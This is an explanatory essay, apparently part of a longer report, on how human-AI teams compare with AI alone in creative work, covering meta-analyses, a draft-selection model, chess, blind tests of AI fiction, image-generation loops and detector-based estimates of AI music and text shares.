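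Holzner and colleagues didn't pool comparisons of teams with AI alone. They did average how teams compared with people alone and how AI compared with people alone, and subtracting the second average from the first would put teams ahead of AI by about 0.32. But the AI-alone results showed signs of publication bias, the tendency for some results to go unpublished. After a standard correction, AI was 0.36 ahead of people, which would put it slightly ahead of the teams. The two averages also came from different studies, so subtracting them can't establish whether teams do better than AI. The one direct comparison that Holzner and colleagues cite found no significant gain from adding people to AI-generated ideas.

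The benefit also depended on who used the AI. Laypeople gained substantially (g = 0.65), but academics and business professionals showed no clear benefit. This is consistent with AI making up for missing skill, and fits less well with the idea that experts and AI improve each other's work, although the studies used short tasks and included few professionals.

### Better works that resemble each other

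AI assistance can improve individual works while making them more alike. Suppose a thousand people ask the same model to help with a story about a lighthouse. Each story might be better than the one its author would have written alone, but several hundred of them might have the same lonely keeper.

Holzner and colleagues found a large loss of diversity when people used AI (g = −0.86), but they had only six results from four studies. A later meta-analysis, *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), pooled 61 results from 19 studies and found a small loss. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous*, reports a loss of 0.33 standard deviations. The smaller estimate is more credible because it is based on ten times as many results. The loss was greater in tasks that restricted people to a narrow range of ideas.

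Both analyses compare people who use AI with people who don't. People bring different requests and tastes to the same model, so what they make with it could well be more varied than what it produces alone, but neither analysis tests this.

### Choosing the best of several drafts

A simple model of selection can explain when a person adds something. Suppose an AI model drafts n songs and a judge picks one to release. The drafts vary in true quality with a standard deviation of σ. The judge can't observe true quality, but gives each draft a score that correlates with it at r, where 0 means that the scores are worthless and 1 means that they are perfect. On average, the chosen song is better than a typical draft by

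gain = r × σ × m(n)

Here m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It is 1.54 for ten drafts and 2.51 for a hundred. A judge with a correlation of 0.6 therefore gains about 0.92σ from ten drafts. Going from ten drafts to a hundred increases the gain by 63%, about as much as raising the judge's correlation from 0.5 to 0.8.

Now suppose that a person and an AI judge both score the drafts, and the team combines their scores. If h is the human's correlation with true quality, a is the AI judge's, and c is the correlation between their scores, the best possible weighting gives the team a correlation of

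√((h² + a² − 2hac) / (1 − c²))

The table works through two illustrative cases with ten drafts. Gains are in units of σ.

| | Weaker AI judge | Stronger AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge's correlation with quality (a) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Human's correlation with quality (h) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Correlation between their scores (c) | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Team's correlation, best weights | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Gain with the AI judge alone | 0.77 | 1.23 |
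| Gain with the human alone | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Gain with both, best weights | 1.06 | 1.23 |
| Gain with both, equal weights | 1.05 | 1.07 |

In the first case, the team chooses better than either judge alone. In the second, the human's scores add nothing, so the team does best to ignore them.

In general, the human's score deserves some positive weight if

h > c × a

For the team to do better than the AI alone, the human's scores must correlate with quality more strongly than their similarity to the AI judge's scores would predict. In the second case, c × a is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which equals the human's own correlation with quality, so the human's scores add no useful information to the AI's.

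A person can therefore be a much worse judge than the AI and still help. If the scores in the second case correlated at only 0.2, the same human, though half as accurate as the AI, would raise the team's correlation from 0.80 to 0.84. This modest gain comes entirely from the human and the AI noticing different things. Such independence may be hard to find. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that human and machine judgments may be correlated because both rely on the same literature, datasets or conventional assumptions. Training an AI judge on people's ratings could also make its scores more like theirs.

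The last row of the table may explain many of the losses in the experiments. When the AI judge is much stronger, giving the two scores equal weight lowers the gain from 1.23 to 1.07. With equal weights, a person would need a correlation of at least 0.59 to improve on this AI judge. A team therefore needs to know how good each partner is, and people who are weak at a task often judge this poorly.

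Cheap drafts also reduce the value of a human judge. In the first case, the AI judge alone could match the team's gain by choosing from about 36 drafts instead of ten. If a draft costs a few cents and a person's time costs $50 an hour, most businesses would buy the extra drafts. A human judge is worth more when drafts are expensive, as with films, or when all the drafts are similar. Halving σ halves the gain from any judge, and more drafts in the same style recover little of that loss.

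The model makes several strong assumptions. It treats quality as a single number and assumes that quality and scores follow a bell curve. The drafts must be independent of one another. Each judge has to score them before seeing the other's opinion, which rarely happened in the experiments on decisions. The correlations also have to stay the same however many drafts there are. That could fail if the AI producing the drafts has learned to produce whatever an AI judge scores highly, because a search through thousands of drafts would then find the ones the judge overrates most.

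The model also leaves out everything a person does besides choosing a draft. In real teamwork, a songwriter who dislikes all ten drafts can change the request, rewrite the chorus or abandon the idea. Collaborators can raise or lower the average quality of the drafts, depending on their skill, and a good one can add more than the formula predicts.

### Human-computer teams in chess

Chess has an unusually long history of human-computer teamwork. In 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½. The following year, Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which each player consults a chess engine (a program that analyses positions) but chooses the moves. He drew the first match, against Veselin Topalov, 3–3.

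Freestyle chess later allowed any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs who were expert in using chess software, playing as ZackS, won a major online freestyle tournament in 2005. Many people had expected grandmasters to win, since they could add their own strength to the engine's. Skill in choosing what to analyze with the engines, and which results to trust, had mattered more than being a strong player.

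In the same year, the German correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel won two games and drew a third against Hydra, the strongest chess computer of the time. Correspondence players take days over each move and can generally use engines. So eight years after Deep Blue's victory, a person could still improve on a computer's play, even though no person could reliably beat the best computers without help.

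People disagree about when human-computer chess teams stopped outperforming engines alone. By 2013, the economist Tyler Cowen and others found it hard to see any major advantage for the teams. In a 2017 freestyle tournament, an engine playing without human help came first, and the best human-computer team came third. Yet Kasparov said that year he was confident a team with the right operator could outperform the top computers. In 2018, the writer James Bridle still claimed that an average player with an average computer could do so.

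The tournament result is better evidence than either claim, but it is a single event. The time limit also matters, because a person with an hour for the whole game can examine few of an engine's suggestions. Human skill seems to have remained important for longer in correspondence chess. Eros Riccio won 14 consecutive world championships on one correspondence server, where his opponents could also use engines. If people had added nothing, the titles should have been spread more evenly, unless Riccio had far more computing power. Most top-level correspondence games now end in draws, which makes any remaining human contribution hard to detect. When both sides play almost perfectly, a slightly better player has few mistakes to exploit.

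The selection model fits this history fairly well. Teams were still valuable after engines first became stronger than people, because people noticed things that engines missed. But the closer a judge is to perfect, the less it misses that someone else could notice. If the AI judge's scores correlated perfectly with quality, the human's scores would correlate with the AI's exactly as much as with quality itself, and the human would add nothing.

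### Where the comparison with chess fails

Chess has agreed rules for who wins. If a grandmaster and an engine choose different moves, they can play the game out, and an engine can improve by playing itself millions of times. A novelist and an AI model that propose different endings have no equivalent test. They could look at sales, reviews, prizes or whether anyone still reads the book in 30 years, but these measures often conflict.

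How closely the AI judge's ratings track quality therefore depends on how we measure quality. A model with data on millions of listeners may well predict next month's streams better than an experienced record producer. The same model could be a poor guide to which album will influence other musicians, because the relevant data would take decades to accumulate. The human-AI team could then lose its advantage when quality is measured by streams but keep it when quality is measured by influence.

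People also have a role in art that they don't have in chess. Fixed rules determine who wins a chess game, but whether a song is moving depends on the people who hear it. An AI model could make a particular editor or producer unnecessary by predicting the audience's response better, but it would still be predicting what people like. Artists can also change what the audience wants by making something that listeners dislike at first and later love.

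The chess precedent is most relevant to creative work with a quick, agreed measure of success, such as advertising images that a company ranks by clicks. In such work, a stronger AI judge could make human selection redundant within years, as it seems to have done in fast chess. For a novel or an album, people may keep disagreeing about whether the human still adds anything, because they disagree about what makes the work good.

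## How good is the art, writing and music that AI makes alone?

In blind tests of short passages, readers often like AI writing at least as much as trained writers' work. The evidence on whole novels is much weaker, and models working alone tend to repeat the same few ideas. People still made some of the decisions in nearly all of these tests, so "AI alone" usually means only that AI produced the entire work.

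### Imitating famous authors

In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery asked 1,634 people who weren't poetry experts to tell poems by ten well-known poets from imitations by GPT-3.5. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. A separate group tended to rate the imitations above the real poems. Porter and Machery suggest that the AI poems were simpler, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the real ones for incoherent machine writing.

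Expert readers were more critical. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, hired 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing. The writers and three AI models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors. All worked from the same instructions, which included 20 sample passages by the author being imitated. For each of 30 of these authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on that author's complete works.

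Readers then saw one human and one AI passage, without being told which was which, and chose the better one. The readers included the expert writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public. In a separate task, readers chose the passage closer to the author's style.

| Share of choices that went to the AI passage | Expert readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
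| Prompted model, writing quality | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted model, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned model, writing quality | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned model, closeness to the author's style | 74% | 80% |

The study mainly reports odds ratios, which make the differences look larger than these shares do. If the AI passage gets a 70% share, its odds are 0.7 / 0.3, or 2.33. The odds ratio divides this by the odds for the human passage, 0.3 / 0.7, which gives 5.4. The table's shares for the prompted models come from reversing that calculation. The experts' "six- to eight-fold" preference for human writing over prompted AI means they chose the human passage about three times in four.

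Fine-tuning narrowly reversed the experts' verdict on quality. The researchers attribute this to fine-tuning having removed familiar features of AI writing, such as frequent clichés. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the passages from prompted models but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models.

The task was harder for the human writers in one respect, because they had to imitate an author's voice from 20 samples, while the fine-tuned model had trained on everything that author had published. People had also already done most of the planning for the models, which, like the writers, received a detailed account of what the passage should contain. The study didn't test a writer working with a model, so it can't show whether a team would have done better than either alone.

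When judging the quality of fine-tuned passages, experts agreed with each other at 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while general readers agreed at only 0.12. The experts therefore mostly agreed on which passage in a pair was better, and in many pairs it was clearly the human one. Each fine-tuned model had only one attempt per author. An expert who asked for five versions and kept the best would probably have beaten the 58%, as the selection model predicts.

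Generating 100,000 words this way cost a median of $81 per author, including the fine-tuning. The human writers would have charged about $25,000 for a novel of that length. But the $81 doesn't cover the work of turning more than 200 separate passages of raw text into a book.

### Can AI hold a novel together?

Writing a novel is a long task in the sense used for AI agents. If a character loses an arm in chapter 3, the writer has to remember it in chapter 30, and forgetting one fact can spoil a plot that depends on it.

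*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2025 and earlier on 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words, using an AI judge to find contradictions. The judge found 0.11 contradictions per 10,000 words in stories by OpenAI's GPT-5 and 0.52 in those by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The number of contradictions grew roughly in proportion to story length. If that continued to 100,000 words, and contradictions occurred independently, GPT-5 would average about one contradiction per novel and have a 32% chance of writing a novel without any. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would average about five and have a less than 1% chance of writing a novel without any.

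These figures depend heavily on the judge. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) adapted the same test for stories of up to 100,000 words. DOME, an older writing system, had about one contradiction per 10,000 words in the first study and between seven and ten in the second. Wan and Chen also found that an AI judge overlooks more contradictions as a text gets longer. For an early version of their own system, the measured rate of contradictions fell by about 40% when the stories grew from 20,000 words to 50,000, with no sign that the writing had improved. They now have the judge check only the last 10,000 words or so against everything that came before.

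Their system writes one chapter at a time from a fixed outline. After each chapter, the model updates a structured record of where each character is, what they know, what has happened, and which plot threads are unresolved, such as an unexplained clue. Compared with writing the whole story at once, this cut contradictions in DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 10,000-word stories from 9.3 to 6.4 per 10,000 words. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it cut them from 8.0 to 6.8, but an ordinary running summary did slightly better, at 6.7. Neither consistency nor the judge's score for writing quality got noticeably worse as stories grew to 100,000 words. Structured notes may therefore help with fiction more than free-form notes helped the agents Khanal and colleagues tested.

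People have read far fewer of these stories. In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), human readers scored 15 long AI stories, and each of three writing systems averaged between 80 and 85 out of 100. The AI judge's scores were 5.7 points higher on average and correlated only moderately with the readers' (0.55). In *Who Wrote the Book* (2026), readers gave ten AI-generated books more than 4 out of 5 for coherence and fluency. But they read only five passages from each book, so they could easily have missed a contradiction between chapters. They also agreed with each other little more than chance would predict (0.17).

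*Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, finds that AI judges rank writing systems much as people do but are unreliable on individual stories. Wan and Chen's comparison between methods is therefore more trustworthy than any single score. Better record-keeping seems able to keep a plot consistent over the length of a novel, but readers might still not want to finish it.

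### Do leading models still write badly?

Many people who read a lot of AI prose in late 2026 thought it was bad. At the end of November, thezvi wrote of AI writing that "AIs remain remarkably bad at it." In *If you think AI can write your book*, a blog post about publishing, Bransford (2026) describes agents, editors and literary journals struggling with floods of poor AI submissions. He says he isn't against AI and has found some of its ideas interesting, but he thinks it is not good at writing a book.

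Editors form this opinion partly from the submissions they recognise as AI. They might take a good AI-assisted story for a person's work, in which case it wouldn't improve their opinion of AI. Some prize juries may have made this mistake. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Fall of Award-Winning Literature* recounts that Pangram found no trace of AI in 13 years of winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, then classed four winners from 2025 and 2026 as 88% to 100% AI-generated. In October, Pangram also flagged the winner of the Caine Prize for African Writing, whose organisers are investigating.

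The writers deny that AI wrote the winning stories. The Commonwealth Foundation reached the same conclusion after examining drafts, notes and time-stamped documents for a month, although it hasn't published the evidence. The Algorithmic Bridge gives Pangram's false-alarm rate as one in 24,000, which would make four false alarms in two years of winners nearly impossible. But the true rate could be higher for this kind of literary prose, and the Foundation had documents that Pangram didn't analyze. Even if Pangram's results are correct, they don't show what AI can do alone, because they don't reveal how many drafts a person rejected.

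More direct evidence against the pessimists is mixed. In *I asked AI to write a novel. It's not so bad*, the journalist David Corn (2026) describes giving Claude a one-paragraph plot about a failed novelist who secretly uses a chatbot. Within minutes he had a 15-chapter novel, which he judged "not so bad". But Corn was only one reader, he knew that AI had written the novel, and the plot was his own.

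Several comparisons of AI and human stories are less favourable to AI. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) compares stories that people and current models wrote to accompany sequences of film images. The human stories scored highest on a combined measure of coherence and were less predictable. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) reviews earlier work and finds AI literature "both shallow and narrow". In one 2024 study it covers, AI stories passed between a tenth and a third as many creativity tests as stories by successful professional authors. Much of the work it reviews used models that are now at least two generations old.

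Experienced users disagree about how well the leading models write. In the same November post, thezvi quotes the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks as saying that Google's Gemini Neon is great at writing. Kelsey Piper, who has tried hard to get good prose out of several models, calls OpenAI's Astra the clear winner. She gives the models the lead-up to a scene in an obscure detective novel and asks for what comes next. She finds that they write better when told to predict the scene than when told to write it.

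Piper's observation suggests that the models can write better than they usually do. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues, 2026) suggests this is because companies train assistants to be helpful, honest and direct, while fiction needs liars, unreliable narrators and people who don't explain themselves. The researchers work for Pageshift Entertainment, which trained a model on about 6,000 out-of-copyright books. They say it writes better than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but they are assessing their own company's product.

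Their explanation fits the results of Chakrabarty and colleagues, where a 2024 model lost badly with expert judges but narrowly won after training on the right books. For short passages, much of the weakness seems to come from how companies train their assistants, and different training can remove it. Nobody has shown the same for a whole novel in a blind comparison with published authors.

### Advertisements and images

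Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, tested a more commercial kind of creative work. They had 2,234 people make advertisements for a think tank's annual report and randomly assigned each person a human or AI partner. The AI agent used GPT-4o and could chat, edit the text, choose a stock photograph or generate a picture with DALL-E 3, but only people could submit an ad. Participants learned only afterwards whether their partner was human. The teams worked in October 2024, and the latest version of the analysis dates from October 2026.

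People working with the agent submitted 50% more ads each (roughly 5.8, compared with 3.8). A pair of people still made more ads per session (about 7.6), so a second person added more output than the agent did, but cost much more.

A separate group then rated the ads on a seven-point scale. The human-AI teams' text scored 0.32 points higher and their images 0.14 points lower. The raters were about equally likely to say they would click on either kind of team's ads. Ju and Aral also ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where people saw them nearly 5 million times. Better text brought more clicks, and there was weak evidence that better images lowered the cost per click. Overall, the two kinds of team did about equally well.

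The experiment had no AI-alone condition, so it can't show whether the person improved on what the agent would have made alone. The image result is a hint that people contributed something. Both kinds of team had the same stock photographs and image generator, so the human pairs' advantage probably came from choosing or requesting better pictures. Image models have improved a lot since DALL-E 3, and a newer agent might choose well enough to remove this advantage.

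The human-AI teams' ads were also roughly 30% more alike, measured by how far each ad's text lay from the average. Teams that handed more of the writing to the agent produced better but less varied text. When people mainly gave the agent task instructions instead of chatting with it as they would with a colleague, the ads were better and no less varied. People chose how to talk to the agent, so this last result could partly reflect differences between the people themselves.

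### Music

For music, the best-known test measures only whether listeners can tell AI tracks from human ones. In a 2025 Ipsos survey for the streaming service Deezer, 9,000 people in eight countries heard three tracks and were asked which were entirely AI-generated, and 97% failed. If passing meant getting all three right, someone who guessed would fail 87.5% of the time, so the result is less striking than it sounds, but it is still good evidence that most listeners can't reliably identify a generated track.

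But a listener who can't tell two songs apart may find both dull. The result also applies only to the tracks that someone picked for the survey. A music generator can make a hundred songs in an afternoon, and if a person chose the most convincing ones, the result reflects human selection as well as the AI's work.

### An image loop with nobody in it

AI's help can also reduce variety, as the meta-analyses found. In 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had people write very short stories, some with up to five story ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with five AI ideas about 8% more novel and 9% more useful (roughly, more publishable) than those written without AI ideas. The stories written with AI ideas were also more similar to one another.

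In that experiment, people still wrote the stories. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, took people out altogether, by connecting two models in a loop:

1. An image model, Stable Diffusion XL, turns a written prompt into a picture.
2. A second model, LLaVA, describes the picture "in vivid, artistic terms", in 50 words or fewer.
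3. The description becomes the next prompt, and the loop starts again. The image model never sees the earlier prompts or pictures.

The researchers ran the loop for 100 rounds from each of 100 very different starting prompts, at seven randomness settings for the describing model. One run began with a prime minister poring over strategy documents before a military action. Later pictures showed people reading in a library, then the library's architecture, and finally a luxurious red room.

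All 700 runs drifted in this way. The final pictures fell into about 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and city streets at night. Hintze and colleagues call these pictures "visual elevator music". More randomness made each step less predictable, but the runs still ended with much the same kinds of pictures. The figure of 12 is approximate because it comes from a statistical method for sorting descriptions into groups, which found more groups when the researchers applied it to each setting separately.

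The loop works like the children's game of telephone. Each description keeps only what fits in 50 words, and the image model fills in the rest with whatever was common in its training data. A detail such as a prime minister can be lost in one round, and later rounds have no way to recover it. The researchers point out that people show a similar drift when they pass stories or drawings along a chain from memory. The result therefore doesn't by itself separate machines from people.

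It tests creation without direction in a very strict sense. Neither model had a goal beyond its next step, compared the new picture with earlier ones, or could reject yet another lighthouse as repetitive. An agent told to make something original, with a memory of its past work and the ability to reject drafts, might behave quite differently.

The researchers got similar results with other models. All 16 combinations of four image models and four describing models ended in clusters of similar pictures. The choice of describing model accounted for about 14% of the variation in how much the content changed from step to step, and the choice of image model for almost none. A better describing model might therefore slow the drift. But all the models tested were fairly small or old.

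There is less evidence on recent models. In *ACVA-Bench* (2026), GPT-Image-2, a newer OpenAI model, drew marriage three times and repeatedly used wedding rings and hearts. For freedom, it repeatedly drew open arms or released birds, while other models used different images. Three pictures per concept is a very small sample, and the test involved no loop, but the newer model evidently repeats certain motifs too.

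Longer starting prompts made no difference either, according to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*. This is unsurprising, because the starting prompt is used only in the first round. Longer descriptions in every round would be a better test. The researchers explored this, but found that their measure of drift wasn't comparable between short and long texts. Scimex also reports that in runs of up to 1,000 rounds, the pictures sometimes kept one generic motif for hundreds of rounds, then switched abruptly to another.

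The same study also used an automatic process that increased variety. To get their 100 starting prompts, the researchers had a language model propose new ones, and a program replaced the least unusual prompt in the set whenever a proposal was more unusual. Over 2,000 rounds, the prompts spread further apart. Unlike the process that drifted to lighthouses, this one had an evaluation step, which compared each new prompt with the others and rejected the familiar ones. People wrote that rule, and being unusual isn't the same as being good, but AI models left alone don't inevitably drift to lighthouses.

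A language model might be able to do some of this rejecting itself. *Is the Judge Its Twin* (2026) finds that post-training makes the stories a model writes more predictable, but barely increases its preference for predictable stories when it judges other ones. If that holds for the largest models, which the study didn't test, a model could recognise that some of the stories it tends to write are dull.

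### What a label does to a work's value

In the poetry study, Porter and Machery also told some readers, correctly or not, that AI had written the poems. Those readers rated the same poems lower, so the label alone accounted for the difference.

The size of this penalty in a real purchase is still uncertain. Chakrabarty and colleagues did not tell readers which passages were AI-written, and say that only a separate experiment could show whether the preference for AI passages would survive disclosure. General readers chose fine-tuned passages 70% of the time and prompted ones 57% of the time. If a label halved the odds of choosing the AI passage, those shares would fall to 54% and 40%, leaving the fine-tuned model slightly ahead of the human writers and the prompted one well behind.

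Publishers can react more strongly than readers. Corn mentions that Macmillan US cancelled a $2 million deal for a crime novel after suspicions arose that its author had used AI. The suspicions didn't change the quality of the manuscript, but a publisher also buys things that a blind test doesn't measure: an author who can give interviews and write a sequel, a clear legal right to the text, and a reputation with readers, who may feel cheated.

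Abundant supply can also keep the price of AI work low even when it rates well in blind tests. If a passable novel costs $81 to generate, thousands of people can offer one, and competition will push the price toward that cost however much readers enjoy the book. Low prices could also help AI novels compete, because some readers who would prefer a human author at the same price may accept a labelled AI novel at a tenth of the price.

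AI work also gets labelled only if its maker discloses the use of AI or someone detects it. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that leading models can now recognise AI prose about as well as specialised detectors, and can often identify the company whose model wrote it. Detection works because most AI prose has recognisable patterns. But the detector almost never caught the fine-tuned passages, which readers liked best. If this continues, the label penalty will fall mainly on careless or honest users of AI.

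### Which decisions people still improve

The experiments gave people very different amounts of control, as the table shows for three of them.

| Decision | Passages in an author's style | Advertisements | Image loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Researchers | Think tank and researchers | Researchers |
| Planning | People, in the instructions | Person and agent | Nobody |
| Executing | AI | Person and agent | AI |
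| Evaluating | Nobody, before the readers | Mostly the person | Nobody |
| Releasing or stopping | Researchers used every passage | Person | Fixed at 100 rounds |

Once a model has the right training, people no longer reliably improve the prose of a short passage. They probably still help by judging which passages are good, because experts agree on this and a default assistant writes many passages that experts reject. For a whole novel, structured notes can take over some of the checking for contradictions. A good writer or editor can still add most by choosing the premise, planning a distinctive story and deciding whether the result is worth reading, although no blind test has yet measured how much.

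In advertising, the agent already wrote good text in 2024, and people's measurable contribution was to the pictures. Advertisers can count clicks, so an AI system that learned from those clicks could take over judging ads sooner than judging fiction. The client would still set the goal and would probably want to approve an ad before it ran under the client's name.

For images more generally, the loop shows that much depends on a person or program noticing that the work has become generic and changing direction, which a person can do at a glance. For songs, the listening test suggests that AI's output sounds convincing enough to most listeners, so any advantage people have probably lies in deciding what the song is about, which version to keep, and whether to release it.

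## How would we know that teamwork is no longer the main way creative work is made?

We can't tell from the figures published so far, because they count AI-generated works without showing who made the decisions behind them. They also vary widely by measure. On Deezer, a French music-streaming service, fully AI-generated songs make up about half of new tracks on the busiest days but probably less than 0.5% of genuine listening. To find out whether teamwork still leads, researchers would need records of who decided what, and blind comparisons of works with and without the human contribution.

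The question also assumes that human-AI teamwork is the main way creative work is made today. Nobody has shown this for any art form, so the first step would be to measure whether it is true.

### Music by several measures

Deezer has unusually detailed figures because it runs a detector on the music it receives. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or more than half of all deliveries on peak days. Deezer gave the same daily number for June, when the share first passed half, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Over half of all new uploads to Deezer are AI*. Some headlines left out "on peak days", but the average share across all days may still be below half.

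We can use earlier figures to work out how many other tracks arrived. The April 2025 figures come from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, and the January 2026 figures come from CelebrityAccess' *Deezer Makes Its AI Detection Tech Available To The Music Industry* (2026).

| | Fully AI-generated tracks a day | Share of deliveries | Other tracks a day (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
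| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 91,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |

AI songs added to the existing supply, and the number of other tracks barely changed. A rising AI share of uploads therefore doesn't mean that musicians are releasing less.

By contrast, fully AI-generated tracks get only 1–3% of streams on Deezer. The company judged up to 85% of those streams fraudulent in 2025, meaning that bots or other automated playback produced them to collect royalties. Across the whole catalogue, the fraudulent share was 8%. If those rates still hold, people playing AI tracks account for 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams, or 0.16% to 0.49% of genuine ones.

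That figure isn't a fair test of what listeners want, because Deezer keeps these tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. It also compares recent AI songs with decades of older music. AI music's share of listening among songs released this year would be more informative, but Deezer hasn't published it. Deezer also sells its detector to the rest of the industry, which gives it a reason to present AI music as a serious problem.

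*Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. This high figure is compatible with AI-generated music's tiny share of listening, because a single track is enough for a person to be counted. If each person had 500 tracks and the AI-generated ones were spread at random, 57% of people would have at least one even if only 0.17% of all the tracks were AI-generated.

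Revenue is harder to interpret because streaming services decide who gets paid. Deezer withholds royalties for streams it identifies as fraudulent. In June 2026 TIDAL set out a policy of paying no royalties for fully AI-generated music, which would keep the AI share of its royalties near zero however many people played the songs. Undetected fraud raises the AI share of royalties, and because services pay from a limited pool, every fake stream takes money from other artists. The Decoder's *The flood of AI music is reshaping how streaming platforms handle new* describes a man in North Carolina who pleaded guilty to collecting more than $8 million with bots and hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs. Until someone caught him, those royalties would have looked like commercial success for AI music.

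Someone who wants the best music available might not care about any of these shares. AI could produce a thousand dull songs a day without becoming the leading source of great albums, and making one masterpiece would hardly change its share of uploads. Anyone who claims that AI has overtaken teamwork therefore needs to say which measure they are using.

### Articles, games and books

Web articles show a similar difference between output and audience. Graphite, a search-marketing company, ran an AI detector on 65,000 English-language articles published between 2020 and May 2025. It found that AI had written most of the text in roughly half of the recent ones, and that this share had stopped growing around May 2024. In a companion study, it estimated that people had written 86% of the articles in Google's search results. Search rankings don't measure reading time, but they suggest that many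 of the AI articles had few readers.

The best count for video games comes from the Steam store, whose owner, Valve, requires developers to disclose AI-generated content. In July 2025, the consultancy Totally Human Media found such disclosures for about 7% of the games on Steam and nearly a fifth of that year's releases. A game counts even if AI made only a few background pictures, so we can learn almost nothing from these figures about how many games AI made alone.

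Since 2023, Amazon has asked self-publishing authors to declare AI-generated text, but it doesn't publish the totals. Amazon considers text AI-generated if an AI tool wrote the first version, even if the author then edited it substantially. A count based on these declarations would group some of the closest human-AI teamwork with books that nobody read before publication.

### Correcting for a detector's errors

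A detector makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of AI-generated works that it flags, and its specificity is the share of other works that it correctly leaves alone. If researchers know both, they can estimate the true share from the share it flags:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. If it flags 40% of works, the true share is 0.35 / 0.85, or about 41%. If it flags 8%, the true share is 0.03 / 0.85, or about 3.5%. The correction is small for the higher share, but it more than halves the lower one.

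Out of 1,000 works, 35 are AI-generated, and the detector flags about 32 of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 965, or about 48. So 60% of the 80 flagged works are false alarms.

The result also depends on knowing the specificity precisely, especially when AI-generated works are rare.

| Flagged share | True share if specificity is 95% | True share if specificity is 97% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 41% | 43% |
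| 8% | 3.5% | 5.7% |
| 5% | 0% | 2.3% |

Sampling adds more uncertainty. If the 8% came from a random sample of 1,000 works, the 95% interval for the corrected share would run from about 1.6% to 5.5%, even if the error rates were known exactly.

Graphite estimated that its detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of human articles and missed 0.6% of AI ones. If those rates apply to the whole web, a flagged share of 50% corresponds to an actual AI share of 48%, so detector errors hardly affect Graphite's main finding.

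The same reasoning suggests that Deezer's figure for uploads is fairly reliable, since a few false alarms matter little when half the tracks are AI-generated. The figure of 57% of new subscribers is much less reliable. If the detector wrongly flagged just one human-made track in a thousand, it would find at least one "AI" track in 39% of 500-track libraries that contained none. RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026) reports Deezer's claim that it filters 99.9% of AI music. Deezer sells the detector, and its claim is about sensitivity, while the 57% figure depends mainly on specificity.

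Deezer's totals also show that a count can change for reasons other than new uploads. Deezer tagged 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025, and its total had passed 42 million by the end of August 2026. The difference averages about 118,000 tracks a day, well above the highest daily delivery Deezer has reported. It may have rescanned older tracks with an improved detector, which would mean it had previously counted some AI songs as human.

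A more serious problem is that sensitivity differs from one AI model to another. Pangram, which caught nearly all the ordinary AI passages in the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, caught only 3% of those from fine-tuned models. Sensitivity that low makes the formula useless. With a specificity of 99%, for example, its denominator would be 0.02, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share would move the estimate by 50 points. If the best AI writing is also the hardest to detect, counts will mostly reflect careless AI writing.

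### Teamwork that the figures miss

Even a perfect detector would identify only who or what carried out the work. Telisha Jones, a poet from Mississippi, writes the words for the AI singer Xania Monet and uses the music generator Suno to turn them into songs. Some of these songs have reached Billboard's charts. A program that analyses the audio would probably class such a song as fully AI-generated, though a person wrote the lyrics and chose which version to release.

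Human-AI teamwork can also be mistaken for purely human work. A *Rolling Stone* investigation, cited by The Decoder, found that leading producers and songwriters were using AI generators but keeping quiet about it for fear of a public backlash. If they take a melody from a generator and record it with a singer and a band, the finished track will pass as human. Deezer's "fully AI-generated" category contains some teamwork, and the rest of its catalogue contains an unknown amount more.

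A detector of AI-generated music can't tell whether a person chose a song from many versions or released it without listening. Suppose 100 songwriters each generate 50 versions of a song and release the best one, while one spammer releases 10,000 songs without playing them. The detector would label all 10,100 songs as fully AI-generated. About 99% of them would be AI-alone work, but the 100 chosen songs might get nearly all the genuine listening.

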